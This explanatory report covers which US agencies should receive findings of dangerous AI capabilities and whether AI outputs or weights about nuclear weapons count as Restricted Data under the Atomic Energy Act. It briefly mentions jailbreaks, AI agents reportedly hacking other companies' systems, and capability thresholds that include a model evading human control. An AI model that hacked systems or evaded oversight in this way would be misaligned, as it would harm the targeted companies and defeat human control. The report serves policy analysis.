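# Which government agencies should receive findings of dangerous AI capabilities, and when AI outputs about nuclear weapons are legally secret

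## What a capability finding is and who in government could receive it

Developers of advanced AI models test them, usually before release, for dangerous abilities such as helping a novice make a pathogen, finding a way into a power company's network, or working out part of a nuclear weapon's design. Evidence that a model can do something of this kind is a capability finding. Government agencies hold much of the expert knowledge about these threats and much of the responsibility for defending people against them, so one practical question is which agency should hear of a finding first. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, some information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it, and it is unclear what that means for text that an AI model writes.

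A developer's test may show that its new model gives real help with a weapon. The company can lower the risk by training the model to refuse such requests, placing filters around it, selling access only to vetted customers, or delaying the release. None of these measures reliably removes the ability from the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves, so a thief who copies the weights gets the ability too. The company also can't expect to be the only one with such a model for long. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) point out in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* that training a model of a given strength becomes cheaper as chips and algorithms improve, which puts the same ability within reach of rivals and later of much smaller groups. Defenders therefore have limited time to prepare, and the company has to decide whom to tell so that someone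 uses that time.

### How a finding differs from a vulnerability and an incident

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can exploit, such as a bug in a hospital's login page that lets strangers read patient records. The person who finds the bug tells the software's maker privately, the maker writes a patch, and the finder makes the bug public once users have had time to install the patch. Security researchers call this coordinated vulnerability disclosure, and O'Brien and colleagues loosely based their proposal for AI on it. An example of a capability finding would be a developer learning halfway through training that its model can find and exploit flaws in the control systems of power and water companies without human help. Unlike the software's maker, the developer has no patch to send out, and an early announcement may do little except tell attackers what is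 now possible.

AI models have vulnerabilities of their own. The best known is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues concede that vulnerabilities and capabilities are harder to tell apart when somebody uses a jailbreak to reach a dangerous ability. It helps to treat such a report as two reports, one about the jailbreak, which the developer can block, and one about the ability, which remains afterward. The same distinction applies to a model that is good at hacking. Each flaw it finds in other people's software is a vulnerability that the software's maker can fix, while the model's skill at finding flaws is the capability.

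An incident is harm or a breach that has already happened. In October 2026, for example, Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* recalled that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported their AI agents hacking into other companies' systems. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes incident reporting as a usually one-way notice from company to authority within a set time after the event. A capability finding has no event from which to set a deadline. A developer may instead voluntarily brief an agency on a new ability or on early results from red-teaming (testing a system by trying to make it do harm), and the Frontier Model Forum (2026) expects such exchanges to be informal and continuing.

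Developers already keep the categories apart when they share information with one another. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's member firms signed an agreement to share information under three headings. *FMF Information Sharing* lists these as vulnerabilities, threats (attempts to break into or manipulate a model) and "capabilities of concern". The last covers abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society, and the Forum's *Progress Update* gives chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, offensive hacking and model autonomy as examples.

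The threshold for a capability finding is harder to define. O'Brien and colleagues took their definition from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The definition covered high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks on a wide range of targets, or helping a system to evade human control. O'Brien and colleagues interviewed 66 experts, many of whom independently called the existing definitions too vague. Under a vague definition, a company that fears penalties for silence may report everything and overwhelm the office that receives the reports, while a company that doubts whether the law protects its report may send nothing.

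### What a finding contains

The phrase "lowering the barrier" implies a comparison, and a finding without one is hard to use. In a hypothetical test, a model correctly answers 70 of 100 questions about laboratory work with viruses. The model adds little if biology graduates with a search engine answer 65 correctly, but a great deal if they answer 20. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much a model adds to what a person could already do without it. An agency needs to know the task, the score, who was in the comparison group and what tools they had.

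How the testers drew out the capability matters as much. They may have typed plain questions, given the model software tools, or trained it further on specialist data (fine-tuning). In a hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, a biological design tool can design viable viruses only after academic researchers add tools and fine-tune it. Such an ability may be unavailable to customers using a company's website but available to anyone who can download the model's weights. The report also has to say whether safeguards were on, because a test with them off measures roughly what someone who stole the model would get, while a test with them on measures what an ordinary user would get.

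Published reports often leave such things out. McCaslin and colleagues wrote *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, because developers' reports often give outsiders too little information to judge whether a test was any good. The standard has 28 criteria in six categories. Governments may see more than the public does. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three model reports from spring 2025 with that standard, and it reports that several developers already share many details of their tests with outside bodies such as national AI safety institutes.

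O'Brien and colleagues would have reports to government include the name of the developer or tester, an identifier for the model, a sensitivity marking, a full account of the dangerous-capability tests and their results, current and planned safeguards, and details of the computing power used in training. The reports would leave out the model's architecture, its training data, and its training and fine-tuning techniques, because a thief could use these to build a competing system. Read strictly, leaving out fine-tuning techniques would cause a problem in their own virus-design case, since an agency that wanted to repeat the result would need to know how the researchers had fine-tuned the tool. Some arrangement for sharing test methods separately from product secrets seems necessary, and they do say that the level of detail needs working out in practice.

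Developers can report a finding before the full dangerous ability appears. *Precursory Capabilities* (2025), from Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, proposes that developers also report the smaller skills that a dangerous act requires, as soon as they see them. This would give defenders more time but also produce more reports about skills that turn out not to matter.

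### The agencies and what each can do

The US body with the widest remit is CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST, the Commerce Secretary re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The present name follows Trump's September 2026 decision to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence".

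NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) describes itself as industry's primary point of contact in the government for testing. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons but not nuclear weapons. For expertise it lacks, CAISSI can turn to TRAINS, a taskforce on testing AI for national security. TRAINS brought together experts from departments including Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies.

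Britain's counterpart is the AI Security Institute, which the government founded as the AI Safety Institute. It tests advanced models, does research on AI safety and passes information between governments, companies and researchers. CAISI and the British institute are both general AI institutes. Their staff know how to get the best performance out of a model and test it for many kinds of risk, but neither institute runs a nuclear stockpile or a public-health laboratory.

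The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, looks after the country's nuclear weapons and works to prevent their spread. Its experts can tell a correct answer about weapon design from a plausible wrong one, which a company's staff usually cannot do. Executive Order 14110 had also told the Energy Department to build tools for checking whether AI outputs amounted to nuclear, chemical or biological threats.

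Two agencies have a strong claim on cyber findings. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency within the Department of Homeland Security, helps defend federal networks and infrastructure such as hospitals and utilities. The National Security Agency (NSA) both defends US systems and breaks into foreign ones. Under the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, NSA's director decides, after classified tests, whether a model's hacking ability makes it a "covered frontier model". CISA is to speed up the defence of civilian networks and help organisations such as rural hospitals and local utilities obtain defensive tools. The order handles software flaws separately from the models that find them, directing the Treasury to form a clearinghouse that would check the flaws and coordinate patches.

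The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is the natural candidate to receive findings about disease. It includes the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, whose laboratories could check some findings by experiment. It also includes an authority that supports the development of vaccines and other medical countermeasures. HHS has issued guidance on how companies that make DNA to order should screen customers' requests. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has had an office for countering weapons of mass destruction, and Biden's order directed DHS to assess how far AI could help people make such weapons.

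In June 2024, O'Brien and colleagues tried to turn this patchwork into a list, with one lead agency for each kind of finding. They called the assignments tentative.

| Kind of finding | Proposed lead agency | Some of the others involved |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | DHS | Energy, Defense, State |
| Biological weapons | HHS | DHS, Defense, State |
| Cyberattack | CISA | Energy, Treasury |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | NNSA | DHS, State, Commerce |
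| Deception and persuasion | CISA | FBI, Federal Election Commission |
| Autonomous behaviour by the model | A team in the central receiving office | Treasury |

NSA, which now makes the central judgement on cyber models, is not on the 2024 list. The bottom row covers AI systems that act on their own. No existing agency was responsible for these, so the list assigned them to an office that did not yet exist.

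### Ordinary classification

How useful an agency is as a receiver of findings depends partly on what it may keep secret and whom it may tell. Most US government secrets fall under President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The order still defined the system in August 2026, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*, a post by the director of the Information Security Oversight Office. Officials mark information Confidential if its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. When there is significant doubt about whether to classify something, they are supposed to leave it unclassified.

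A security clearance alone does not entitle a person to read a secret. An agency must find the person eligible, and the person must sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need to know", meaning they need the information for a particular lawful government task. A biologist with a Top Secret clearance has no right to read files on submarines unless their work requires them.

Information can be classified under the order only if four conditions are met. An official with the authority to classify must decide to do so. The information must fall into a listed category, such as the development of weapons of mass destruction or the capabilities of systems relating to national security. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage that release would cause. And the information must be "owned by, produced by or for, or ... under the control of" the US government.

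The last condition matters most for AI companies. If a developer tests its own model with its own staff and money, the result is private information, and on a plain reading no official can classify it under this order. An official can classify the result if NSA runs the test or a contractor runs it for the government. The order is less clear about a private report that a company hands over, because it does not define "control". An agency might claim control of the copy in its own files while the company keeps an original that it is free to discuss. Contractors who produce something they believe needs classification must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

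Secrecy can also limit what an agency tells a company that has reported a finding. If the agency does further tests and classifies the results, it can show them only to company employees who have clearances and a need to know. The June 2026 order allows officials to share their assessments of models with developers "as appropriate", but it does not set aside these requirements. The 2009 order lets an agency head disclose classified information to people without clearances in an emergency, when there is an imminent threat to life. A warning about a model that might help someone build a weapon in a year's time would probably not qualify.

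The 2009 order leaves Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear weapons information, to the Atomic Energy Act. Under that act, information can be Restricted Data even if the government does not own it.

### Three answers on routing

Proposals for where a developer should send a finding fall into three groups. The first would send it to the specialist agency responsible for the threat, which would be NNSA for a nuclear finding, HHS for a biological one, and NSA or CISA for a cyber one. The June 2026 order takes this approach to cyber by leaving NSA to judge models.

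Findings could also go to a general AI institute. Apollo Research recommends that AI safety institutes and similar bodies, such as the European Union's AI Office, receive early findings, coordinate the response and alert one another. It also recommends that they classify the information or mark it as controlled where necessary. In the United States, classifying it would require an official with classification authority, and CAISI's stated role is to lead unclassified evaluations.

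O'Brien and colleagues favour the third, a clearing house. A single office, which they call the coordinator, would receive findings, sort them and pass the serious ones to the agencies able to act. In their hypothetical cyber case, the developer reports to the coordinator, which sends the report to CISA. CISA repeats the test and alerts the National Security Council, while the developer tightens security around the model. Under their proposal, companies could still keep direct arrangements with particular agencies. The clearing house would guarantee a minimum of sharing but would not be the only permitted channel.

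## How the Atomic Energy Act makes nuclear-weapons information secret from its creation

A company is not entirely free to choose whom to tell about a finding that concerns nuclear weapons, because the Atomic Energy Act may already make the information secret. Lawyers and officials call such information "born secret" or "born classified" because no official has to decide to make it secret.

### From voluntary secrecy to a statute

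Physicists kept secrets about nuclear fission before any law required it. Arvin Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* describes how Leo Szilard, a physicist at Columbia University, began urging colleagues in February 1939 to withhold results that might help Nazi Germany build a bomb. By June 1940 a committee of scientists was reviewing papers on fission before journals printed them. The United States was not yet at war, and the government's uranium committee had shown no interest in controlling publication.

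One of the papers that scientists withheld reported how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, which indicated that graphite would work very well in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Quist thinks the German weapons effort might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American result. This episode is about the best argument for making information secret at once, because the researchers mostly worked at universities, no official had classified anything, and one ordinary journal article could have given the result away.

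After the war, Congress created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and had to decide how much of the science to control. Senator Brien McMahon's first bill, in December 1945, would have left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information. A witness told the Senate committee that in his experience the two ran into one another "in indescribable confusion". Early in 1946, news broke of Soviet spying on atomic work in the United States and Canada. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, passed that summer, did not distinguish between science and technique. It restricted "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material to produce power, except data that the Commission decided it could safely publish. Anyone who passed on restricted data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty if the jury recommended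 it.

Quist quotes two early commentators who compared the information rules to the customs of a tribe that builds a walled temple around its image of the war god, fearing that someone will steal or copy it. The rules were less strange in 1946 than they look now, because the government then controlled every stage of atomic energy, from uranium ore to finished bombs. Nearly all atomic information therefore originated in government facilities, and although the law also covered private discoveries, there were hardly any.

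That changed after 1954, when Congress rewrote the Act. President Eisenhower had offered to share civil nuclear technology with other countries, and American companies wanted to build power reactors. Congress added weapon "design" to the definition of Restricted Data and left the rest almost unchanged, but made it easier to release information. Under the 1946 Act the Commission could release only data whose publication would not "adversely" affect defence and security. Since 1954 the test has been whether publication would carry "undue risk", which leaves officials more room for judgement. The Commission then declassified a great deal of information about reactors, and from 1955 it also let companies with permits use some Restricted Data in civil work.

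Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, and the Department of Energy has had the power to declassify Restricted Data since 1977. The word "Commission" remains in the statute, and in the secrecy provisions it now generally means the Department of Energy.

### What the definition includes

The current definition, in section 2014(y) of the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for the Act, begins with the words "all data concerning" and then lists three subjects:

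- the "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons"
- "the production of special nuclear material", which chiefly means plutonium and enriched uranium
- "the use of special nuclear material in the production of energy"

The only exception is for data that the government has declassified, or removed from the category, under section 2162.

The born-secret reading rests on the breadth of the definition of Restricted Data, which applies regardless of who produced the data, where, with whose money or from what sources. The definition doesn't require an official to examine the data or anyone to show that its release would do harm. A physicist working alone at home with library books might have an original idea about the design of a nuclear weapon. Under the Act, "design" includes research and development data, and "research and development" includes "theoretical analysis", so her notes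 concern weapon design even if she never touches any equipment. The government has not declassified the idea, because no official knows about it. Her notes are therefore Restricted Data as soon as she writes them, whereas under the ordinary classification system they would be private papers.

The Act does not describe Restricted Data as classified. Quist explains that its classification is an inference from the government's power to declassify it. He writes that the government has no power to determine that information is Restricted Data, but adds in a footnote that this is not strictly true, because the Energy Department decides whether a given piece of information fits the definition. So although the physicist's notes are legally secret without any decision, in practice nobody can be sure of their status until someone in the department has read them.

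Critics of the doctrine mainly object that the definition is too broad. Read literally, it covers an undergraduate lecture on how a power station uses enriched uranium, because the lecture concerns the use of special nuclear material to produce energy. The lecture would be secret if the government had not declassified the subject. Published facts are also covered unless an official has declassified them. Quist notes that a Commission guidebook from about 1973 treated information on foreign nuclear programmes as Restricted Data unless the Commission had removed it from that category. On that view, a French weapon designer's notes are secret under American law. Donald Woodbridge, a former classification officer for an Energy Department contractor, said the words "born classified" gave people in his profession "unanswerable authority".

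Some provisions of the Act favor openness. Section 2161 commits the government to encourage the free exchange of scientific and technical information on atomic energy, and section 2166 bars it from restricting information except as a law allows. Neither provision narrows the definition of Restricted Data, but a lawyer arguing for a modest reading of "all data" would cite them first.

### How data is released and who may see it

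Section 2162 of Title 42 of the U.S. Code governs how information leaves the Restricted Data category. The Energy Department must keep Restricted Data under continuous review and declassify whatever it finds can be published without undue risk. For data mainly about the military use of weapons, the Energy and Defense departments decide together, and the President settles any disagreement. The two departments can also move such data into the ordinary defence classification system, so that soldiers with military clearances can read it. Officials call this information Formerly Restricted Data, a name that misleads many people because the information is still classified. A 2013 amendment lets the departments move weapon-design information back into Restricted Data, and the March 2026 edition of the U.S. Code keeps that provision.

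The person who discovered the information has no formal role in this process. The physicist could ask the department to declassify her notes, but she can't declassify them herself, even by publishing them.

Under section 2165 of the U.S. Code, the department normally may not let anyone see Restricted Data until investigators have reported on the person's "character, associations, and loyalty" and the department has found that access would not endanger national security. It can accept another agency's investigation if that agency has granted the person a clearance. Companies seeking contracts or licences must agree in writing to keep uncleared people away from the data. Foreign governments can receive Restricted Data only under formal agreements, and American officials may share it to improve another country's weapons only if that country has already made substantial progress on its own.

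Quist points out that the Act does not forbid anyone to produce Restricted Data, but a private person who produced it might have no right to possess it, because they lacked a clearance or a need to know.

### The offences and the state of mind each requires

Sections 2274 to 2277 of the U.S. Code create the main crimes. They differ in who can commit them and in what the person must have intended, known or had reason to believe.

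| Section | Conduct | Who can commit it | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2274(a) | Communicating Restricted Data | Anyone who has it, lawfully or not | Intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage | Life in prison, a $100,000 fine, or both |
| 2274(b) | Communicating Restricted Data | Anyone who has it, lawfully or not | Reason to believe that the data will be used for either purpose | Ten years in prison, a $50,000 fine, or both |
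| 2275 | Acquiring Restricted Data | Anyone | Intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage | Life in prison, a $100,000 fine, or both |
| 2276 | Removing, altering or destroying records used in certain nuclear work | Anyone | Intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage | Life in prison, a $20,000 fine, or both |
| 2277 | Telling an unauthorised person | Mainly present and former officials, soldiers, contractors, licensees and their employees | Acting knowingly, with knowledge or reason to believe that the data is restricted and the recipient unauthorised | A $12,500 fine |

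A spy falls under 2274(a). A journalist who only wants to inform readers could still commit the offence in 2274(b) if they have reason to believe that a foreign government will use the article to its advantage. The phrase "any foreign nation" on its face includes allies. Unlike 2277, section 2274 does not expressly require the speaker to know, or have reason to believe, that the data is restricted, although a court might well read in that requirement.

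For a private person, the criminal law is narrower than the phrase "born secret" suggests. Suppose the physicist shows her notes to her sister, a music teacher who will never use them. The physicist does not intend to injure the country and has no reason to think that anyone will. The offence in section 2277 of the U.S. Code is aimed at insiders, which she has never been, so on the wording of these sections she has probably committed no crime. A weapons-laboratory employee who did the same could be fined. Quist writes that once Restricted Data exists, the Act prohibits communicating it to unauthorised people, but for outsiders the criminal sections require more than the communication itself.

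Section 2271 of the U.S. Code allows only the Attorney General to bring an action for a violation. Prosecutors have ten years to bring charges under sections 2274 to 2276. Congress removed the death penalty in 1969.

The government can seek to stop a disclosure before it happens. Under 42 U.S.C. § 2280, if the Department of Energy judges that someone "is about to engage" in a violation of the Act, the Attorney General can ask a court to forbid it. The judge may grant the order without a criminal trial, but the department must first show that the planned disclosure would violate the Act. In a case against a magazine, the government would have to rely on section 2274(b) and argue about what the editors had reason to believe about how the information would be used.

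### When private people produce Restricted Data

For decades the government relied on requests to control private nuclear information. In March 1950 the Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed the printing plates that carried them, along with 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s four companies stopped their private research on gas centrifuges for enriching uranium when the Commission asked them to. Because everyone complied, no judge had to decide whether the Commission could have forced them to comply.

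The Energy Department first published formal rules on classifying and declassifying Restricted Data in 1998, as Part 1045 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Under those rules, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy could classify private information as Restricted Data, and they had to do so "personally and in writing". Neither could delegate the decision, so no junior official could declare a private researcher's work secret.

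It is also hard to reconcile with a statute that already makes the information secret. The Secretary's signature may merely confirm a status that the information has had since its creation, or the department may not treat private information as Restricted Data until the Secretary signs. Quist criticises the same rules for telling officials not to "classify" information when there is significant doubt about the need. He argues that the Act itself classifies the information and officials can only declassify it, and he doubts that the Act allows them this discretion. A regulation cannot repeal a statute, so the 1998 rules would not necessarily save a private author from prosecution. But prosecutors would probably find it harder to prove "reason to believe" against an author whose work the Secretary had never ruled on.

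The first decision under the rule came on 26 June 2001, when the Secretary determined that certain privately produced information about SILEX (Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation) was Restricted Data. SILEX is a method of enriching uranium with lasers that the Australian company Silex Systems developed. The information has nothing to do with bomb design, which shows how much the second item in the definition can cover.

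SILEX is an imperfect example of information that is secret at birth. Under procedures that the Commission published in 1967 and 1972, researchers could work openly on new ways of separating isotopes, other than gaseous diffusion and gas centrifuges, until the work showed a "reasonable potential" for separating practical quantities of special nuclear material. The information became classified only then, at what Quist calls "adolescence". A laser method would fall under this exception, so an early and unpromising SILEX experiment could apparently have stayed unclassified.

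Writers on nuclear secrecy often mention another private case. In 1976, John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, used public sources to write a paper on how to design an atomic bomb. He wanted to show that an average student could do it and that the government therefore needed stronger safeguards on plutonium. According to *AI "Born Secret"?*, an analysis from Princeton by Kylie Zhang and Henderson, the government classified Phillips's paper and made it illegal to distribute.

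That claim may be wrong. Quist's list of the main disputes over privately produced Restricted Data, which runs from the *Scientific American* article to SILEX, does not include Phillips. Phillips also wrote his paper 22 years before the rule that required a written decision by the Secretary, so the absence of such a decision is not evidence either way. If the paper contained weapon-design data that the government had not released, then on the born-secret reading it was Restricted Data from the day he wrote it, and officials did not need to classify it. Officials may have told Phillips to keep the paper to himself, and later writers may have described this as classification. The case is better evidence of how far a student could get with a library than of how the government applies the Act, but it is limited evidence even of what a student could do, since nobody built or tested the design.

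### The *Progressive* case

In 1979 the government finally met a publisher who would not comply. Howard Morland, a freelance writer without a security clearance, had written an article called "The H-Bomb Secret" for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin. He had read public sources, visited weapons plants with the Energy Department's permission, and interviewed scientists and department employees. Morland and his editors believed that secrecy kept citizens out of decisions about nuclear weapons, and they wanted to show that little of the supposed secret was actually secret. When a draft reached the department, officials concluded that parts of it were Restricted Data and asked the magazine to remove them. The editors refused, and in March 1979 the Justice Department sued to stop publication.

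The magazine's main defence was that Morland had worked from open sources. According to Zhang and Henderson, the government conceded that the nuclear science was in the public domain and argued that the danger lay in presenting concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". Similarly, a bank's opening hours, alarm model and guard shift times may each be easy to learn, but a page listing them together could help someone plan a robbery. The government's argument is easy to make under the Act, which has no exception for public facts that the government has not declassified, but much harder to make under the Constitution, because journalists and scientists routinely combine public facts in their work.

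The constitutional objection was that the government was asking for a prior restraint, an order that forbids speech before it happens. American courts are more suspicious of such orders than of punishment afterwards, because the public never sees the material and so cannot judge whether the censor was right. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court allowed such orders in a few cases, such as to keep troop movements secret in wartime. In 1971 it refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War. Critics of the born-secret doctrine add that the phrase "all data concerning" is too broad to give writers enough warning of what is forbidden, and that the government is claiming control over thoughts it never owned. In court, the editors could not read some of the government's evidence because it was secret and they had refused security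 clearances.

The government replied that its request was much narrower than the censorship it had sought in 1971. It argued that the disputed passages were technical and that Morland could make his political argument without them. Congress had also passed a statute on exactly this kind of information, with an express power to seek injunctions, whereas no such statute had covered the Pentagon Papers. Finally, the government argued that no later punishment could undo the harm if another country used the article to build a hydrogen bomb.

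Judge Robert Warren sided with the government, with evident reluctance, and issued a temporary order on 9 March and a preliminary injunction on 26 March. He accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb at home from a magazine article, but he thought the article might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He was not persuaded that all the information was available to the public in the same form. He compared the technical passages to reports of troop movements in wartime, so he held that the case fell within the exception from *Near*. He also decided that wrongly ruling for the magazine could do far more harm than wrongly ruling against it.

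Warren also had to find that the editors had "reason to believe" that the data would injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Zhang and Henderson argue that he read this requirement narrowly, more or less treating it as met once the government had shown that the information could do harm. If other judges took the same approach, the state-of-mind requirement in section 2274(b) would protect publishers very little. The government could write to an editor that an article was dangerous, and the letter would be strong evidence that the editor had reason to believe it.

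A researcher later found weapons reports that the government had declassified by mistake on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, and in June he refused. In September, days after the appeals court heard arguments, a Madison newspaper printed a letter from Charles Hansen, a programmer with an interest in nuclear weapons, that contained much the same information as Morland's article. The government then dropped the suit, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue.

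Both sides could claim that this proved them right. The magazine had argued that others could work out what Morland had, and Hansen's letter supports that. But Hansen wrote it after months of publicity about the lawsuit had made it known that the article contained something worth hiding. An injunction against a private author can therefore draw attention to the secret it is supposed to protect, which gives officials a practical reason to prefer quiet requests like the one to *Scientific American*.

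The case settled very little law. A preliminary injunction keeps things as they are until a trial, and there was no trial. The appeals court never ruled, and one district judge's order does not bind other courts. Warren's reasoning also relied heavily on the destructive power of the hydrogen bomb, so it is a poor guide to how a court would treat less alarming information, such as an improved method of enriching uranium. Quist, writing in the early 2000s, knew of no other case in which the government had taken a private party to court for refusing to comply over Restricted Data. Warren's order therefore remains the closest the courts have come to deciding whether the government may silence someone who worked out a nuclear secret from public sources.

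## Whether an AI model's answers or weights can be Restricted Data

The *Progressive* case concerned an article that a person had written. Zhang and Henderson ask how the Atomic Energy Act applies when a language model produces the text. No court has considered this question, so they extrapolate from the statute's wording and Judge Warren's order.

Zhang and Henderson start from the definition of Restricted Data, which does not depend on who produced the information or from what sources. A model that combines public facts into working instructions for a nuclear weapon may therefore produce Restricted Data, just as Morland did, and giving that text to a user may be communicating it. If a developer publishes weights from which anyone can extract such information, they argue, the weights, or at least the ones that encode it, may be secret from the moment of training. If the developer keeps the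 weights private and can stop the model from revealing the information, perhaps only the outputs are secret. Zhang and Henderson conclude that the government may already have the power to block the release of some models. They add that the Energy Secretary or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civil reactors, could subpoena a developer in order to evaluate its model's outputs.

### Who communicates when a model answers

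If a crime occurs when a model communicates Restricted Data, the developer or the user commits it. Zhang and Henderson write of a model being held liable, but a court cannot fine or imprison software, and the Act's definition of a "person" lists individuals, companies and public bodies, not machines.

When a chatbot runs on a company's own servers, the developer is the obvious party to hold responsible for disclosing an answer. The company's computers send the text to the customer, and automating the sending does not usually relieve a company of responsibility. But section 2274 applies only to someone who already possesses, controls or has access to the information, and nobody at the company could have read the answer before the customer typed the question, because it did not exist as text. A defence lawyer would say that the company could not disclose what it did not have. A prosecutor would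 reply that the section also covers things "incorporating" Restricted Data, that the weights incorporated the answer all along, and that the company controlled the weights. So even a case about a single output may depend on whether the weights incorporate Restricted Data.

If the developer has published the weights, the case depends entirely on them. A user who downloads the model and runs it on a laptop gets the answer from their own machine, so the developer's only act of communication was publishing the weights, perhaps months earlier.

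### Whether weights can contain a secret

Training adjusts a model's weights, which are billions of numbers, together. It does not store the training text in files that an engineer can open, and information comes out only when someone supplies a prompt. That alone probably would not put the weights outside the Act. A compressed copy of a secret report is also unreadable until someone decompresses it, but few judges would accept that the copy was not secret.

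The comparison works best if the secret was in the training data, for example because a leaked document was on the web, and a short prompt reliably retrieves it. It works less well if the model derives the answer from textbook physics over many steps, perhaps with calculation software. In that case the weights contain a skill, and the secret first exists when someone uses the model to work it out. A physicist may have the same skill, but the Act does not make that skill Restricted Data before she has worked out the secret. Zhang and Henderson recognise this difficulty. They say that systems that could reconstruct nuclear secrets through research and tools, in particular, raise the question of when a synthesis becomes classified.

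Most real models would fall between these cases. One tester may need a page of hints to get an answer that another gets with a single question after fine-tuning the model. Whether the weights "contain" the information would depend on how much work a court expected an adversary to do to extract it.

The suggestion that only some of the weights might be secret is hard to apply, because models spread what they have learned across many weights and researchers cannot reliably identify which ones hold a given fact. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis by two researchers at AI safety organisations, notes that even specialists largely don't understand how models work inside. In practice, a developer would have to treat either all of the weights as secret or none of them.

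The status of weights also probably should not differ between open and closed models. The definition of Restricted Data applies however well the information is guarded. If the weights of an open model are Restricted Data because the information is in them, the same weights on a private server are Restricted Data too. Zhang and Henderson themselves call safeguards added after training "fairly porous", which makes them a poor basis for deciding whether weights are Restricted Data. A filter does affect whether the company communicates anything and whether it has reason to expect harm, so it seems better to say that a good filter lowers the developer's risk of committing an offence without changing the status of the weights. On that reading, however, a company could hold Restricted Data from some unrecorded moment in training, on rented servers that people without clearances maintain.

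A court could avoid this result by holding that "data" means information a person can read. Mark and Scher explain that the court would decide this for itself, because in *Loper Bright* (2024) the Supreme Court stopped courts from deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. Under the major questions doctrine, courts also expect clear authority from Congress before an agency regulates something of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that no agency can currently restrict the release of open weights in general, and that a licensing scheme would need a new law.

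A narrow version of Zhang and Henderson's position is consistent with that conclusion. If the government had evidence that a particular model yields weapon-design data, it would need only the injunction power in section 2280 to stop the developer from publishing it. An Energy Department rule that presumed that every model above some capability level is Restricted Data would be much easier to overturn.

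### What the developer or the user must know

Even if an output is Restricted Data, a private person commits an offence under section 2274 only if they intend to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or have reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. A foreign agent who gets a weapon design from a chatbot commits the offence of acquiring Restricted Data under section 2275, but the company that unwittingly supplied it lacks the required intent. A curious student who asks the same question and tells nobody has probably committed no crime.

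For the developer, the dispute is whether it had "reason to believe" that its model's nuclear outputs could injure the United States. Zhang and Henderson point to developers' own published warnings. In October 2024, Anthropic said it had warned a year earlier of "real risks in the cyber and CBRN domains within 2-3 years" (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), and that it was now substantially closer to them. Because Warren required little on this point, Zhang and Henderson think it "not a far stretch" to claim that a developer had reason to believe this.

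This is more of a stretch than they acknowledge. The statute refers to "such data", meaning the particular information that the person communicated, and to what will happen to it. A forecast that models may become dangerous in several fields is not a belief about a particular text. The editors of *The Progressive* had the article, and the government had told them which parts it objected to, so they knew far more than a developer that has never seen the output.

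Specific knowledge would change this. If testers reported a weapons answer that experts judged accurate, and the company then published the weights where countries that want a bomb could get them, a prosecutor would have little need for the company's old blog posts to prove what it knew. A company that warned of nuclear risks and then released its model without testing for them is a harder case. Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, and a published warning might help show that the company chose not to look. But if courts counted warnings alone as reason to believe, lawyers would advise developers to stop publishing them, and the public and the government would know less about the risk.

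Federal contractors are easier to convict, because section 2277 does not require proof that they intended or expected injury to the country. Its wording appears to cover contractors of any federal agency, and several large AI developers sell to the government. The fine is small, but a conviction could cost a company far more in lost contracts.

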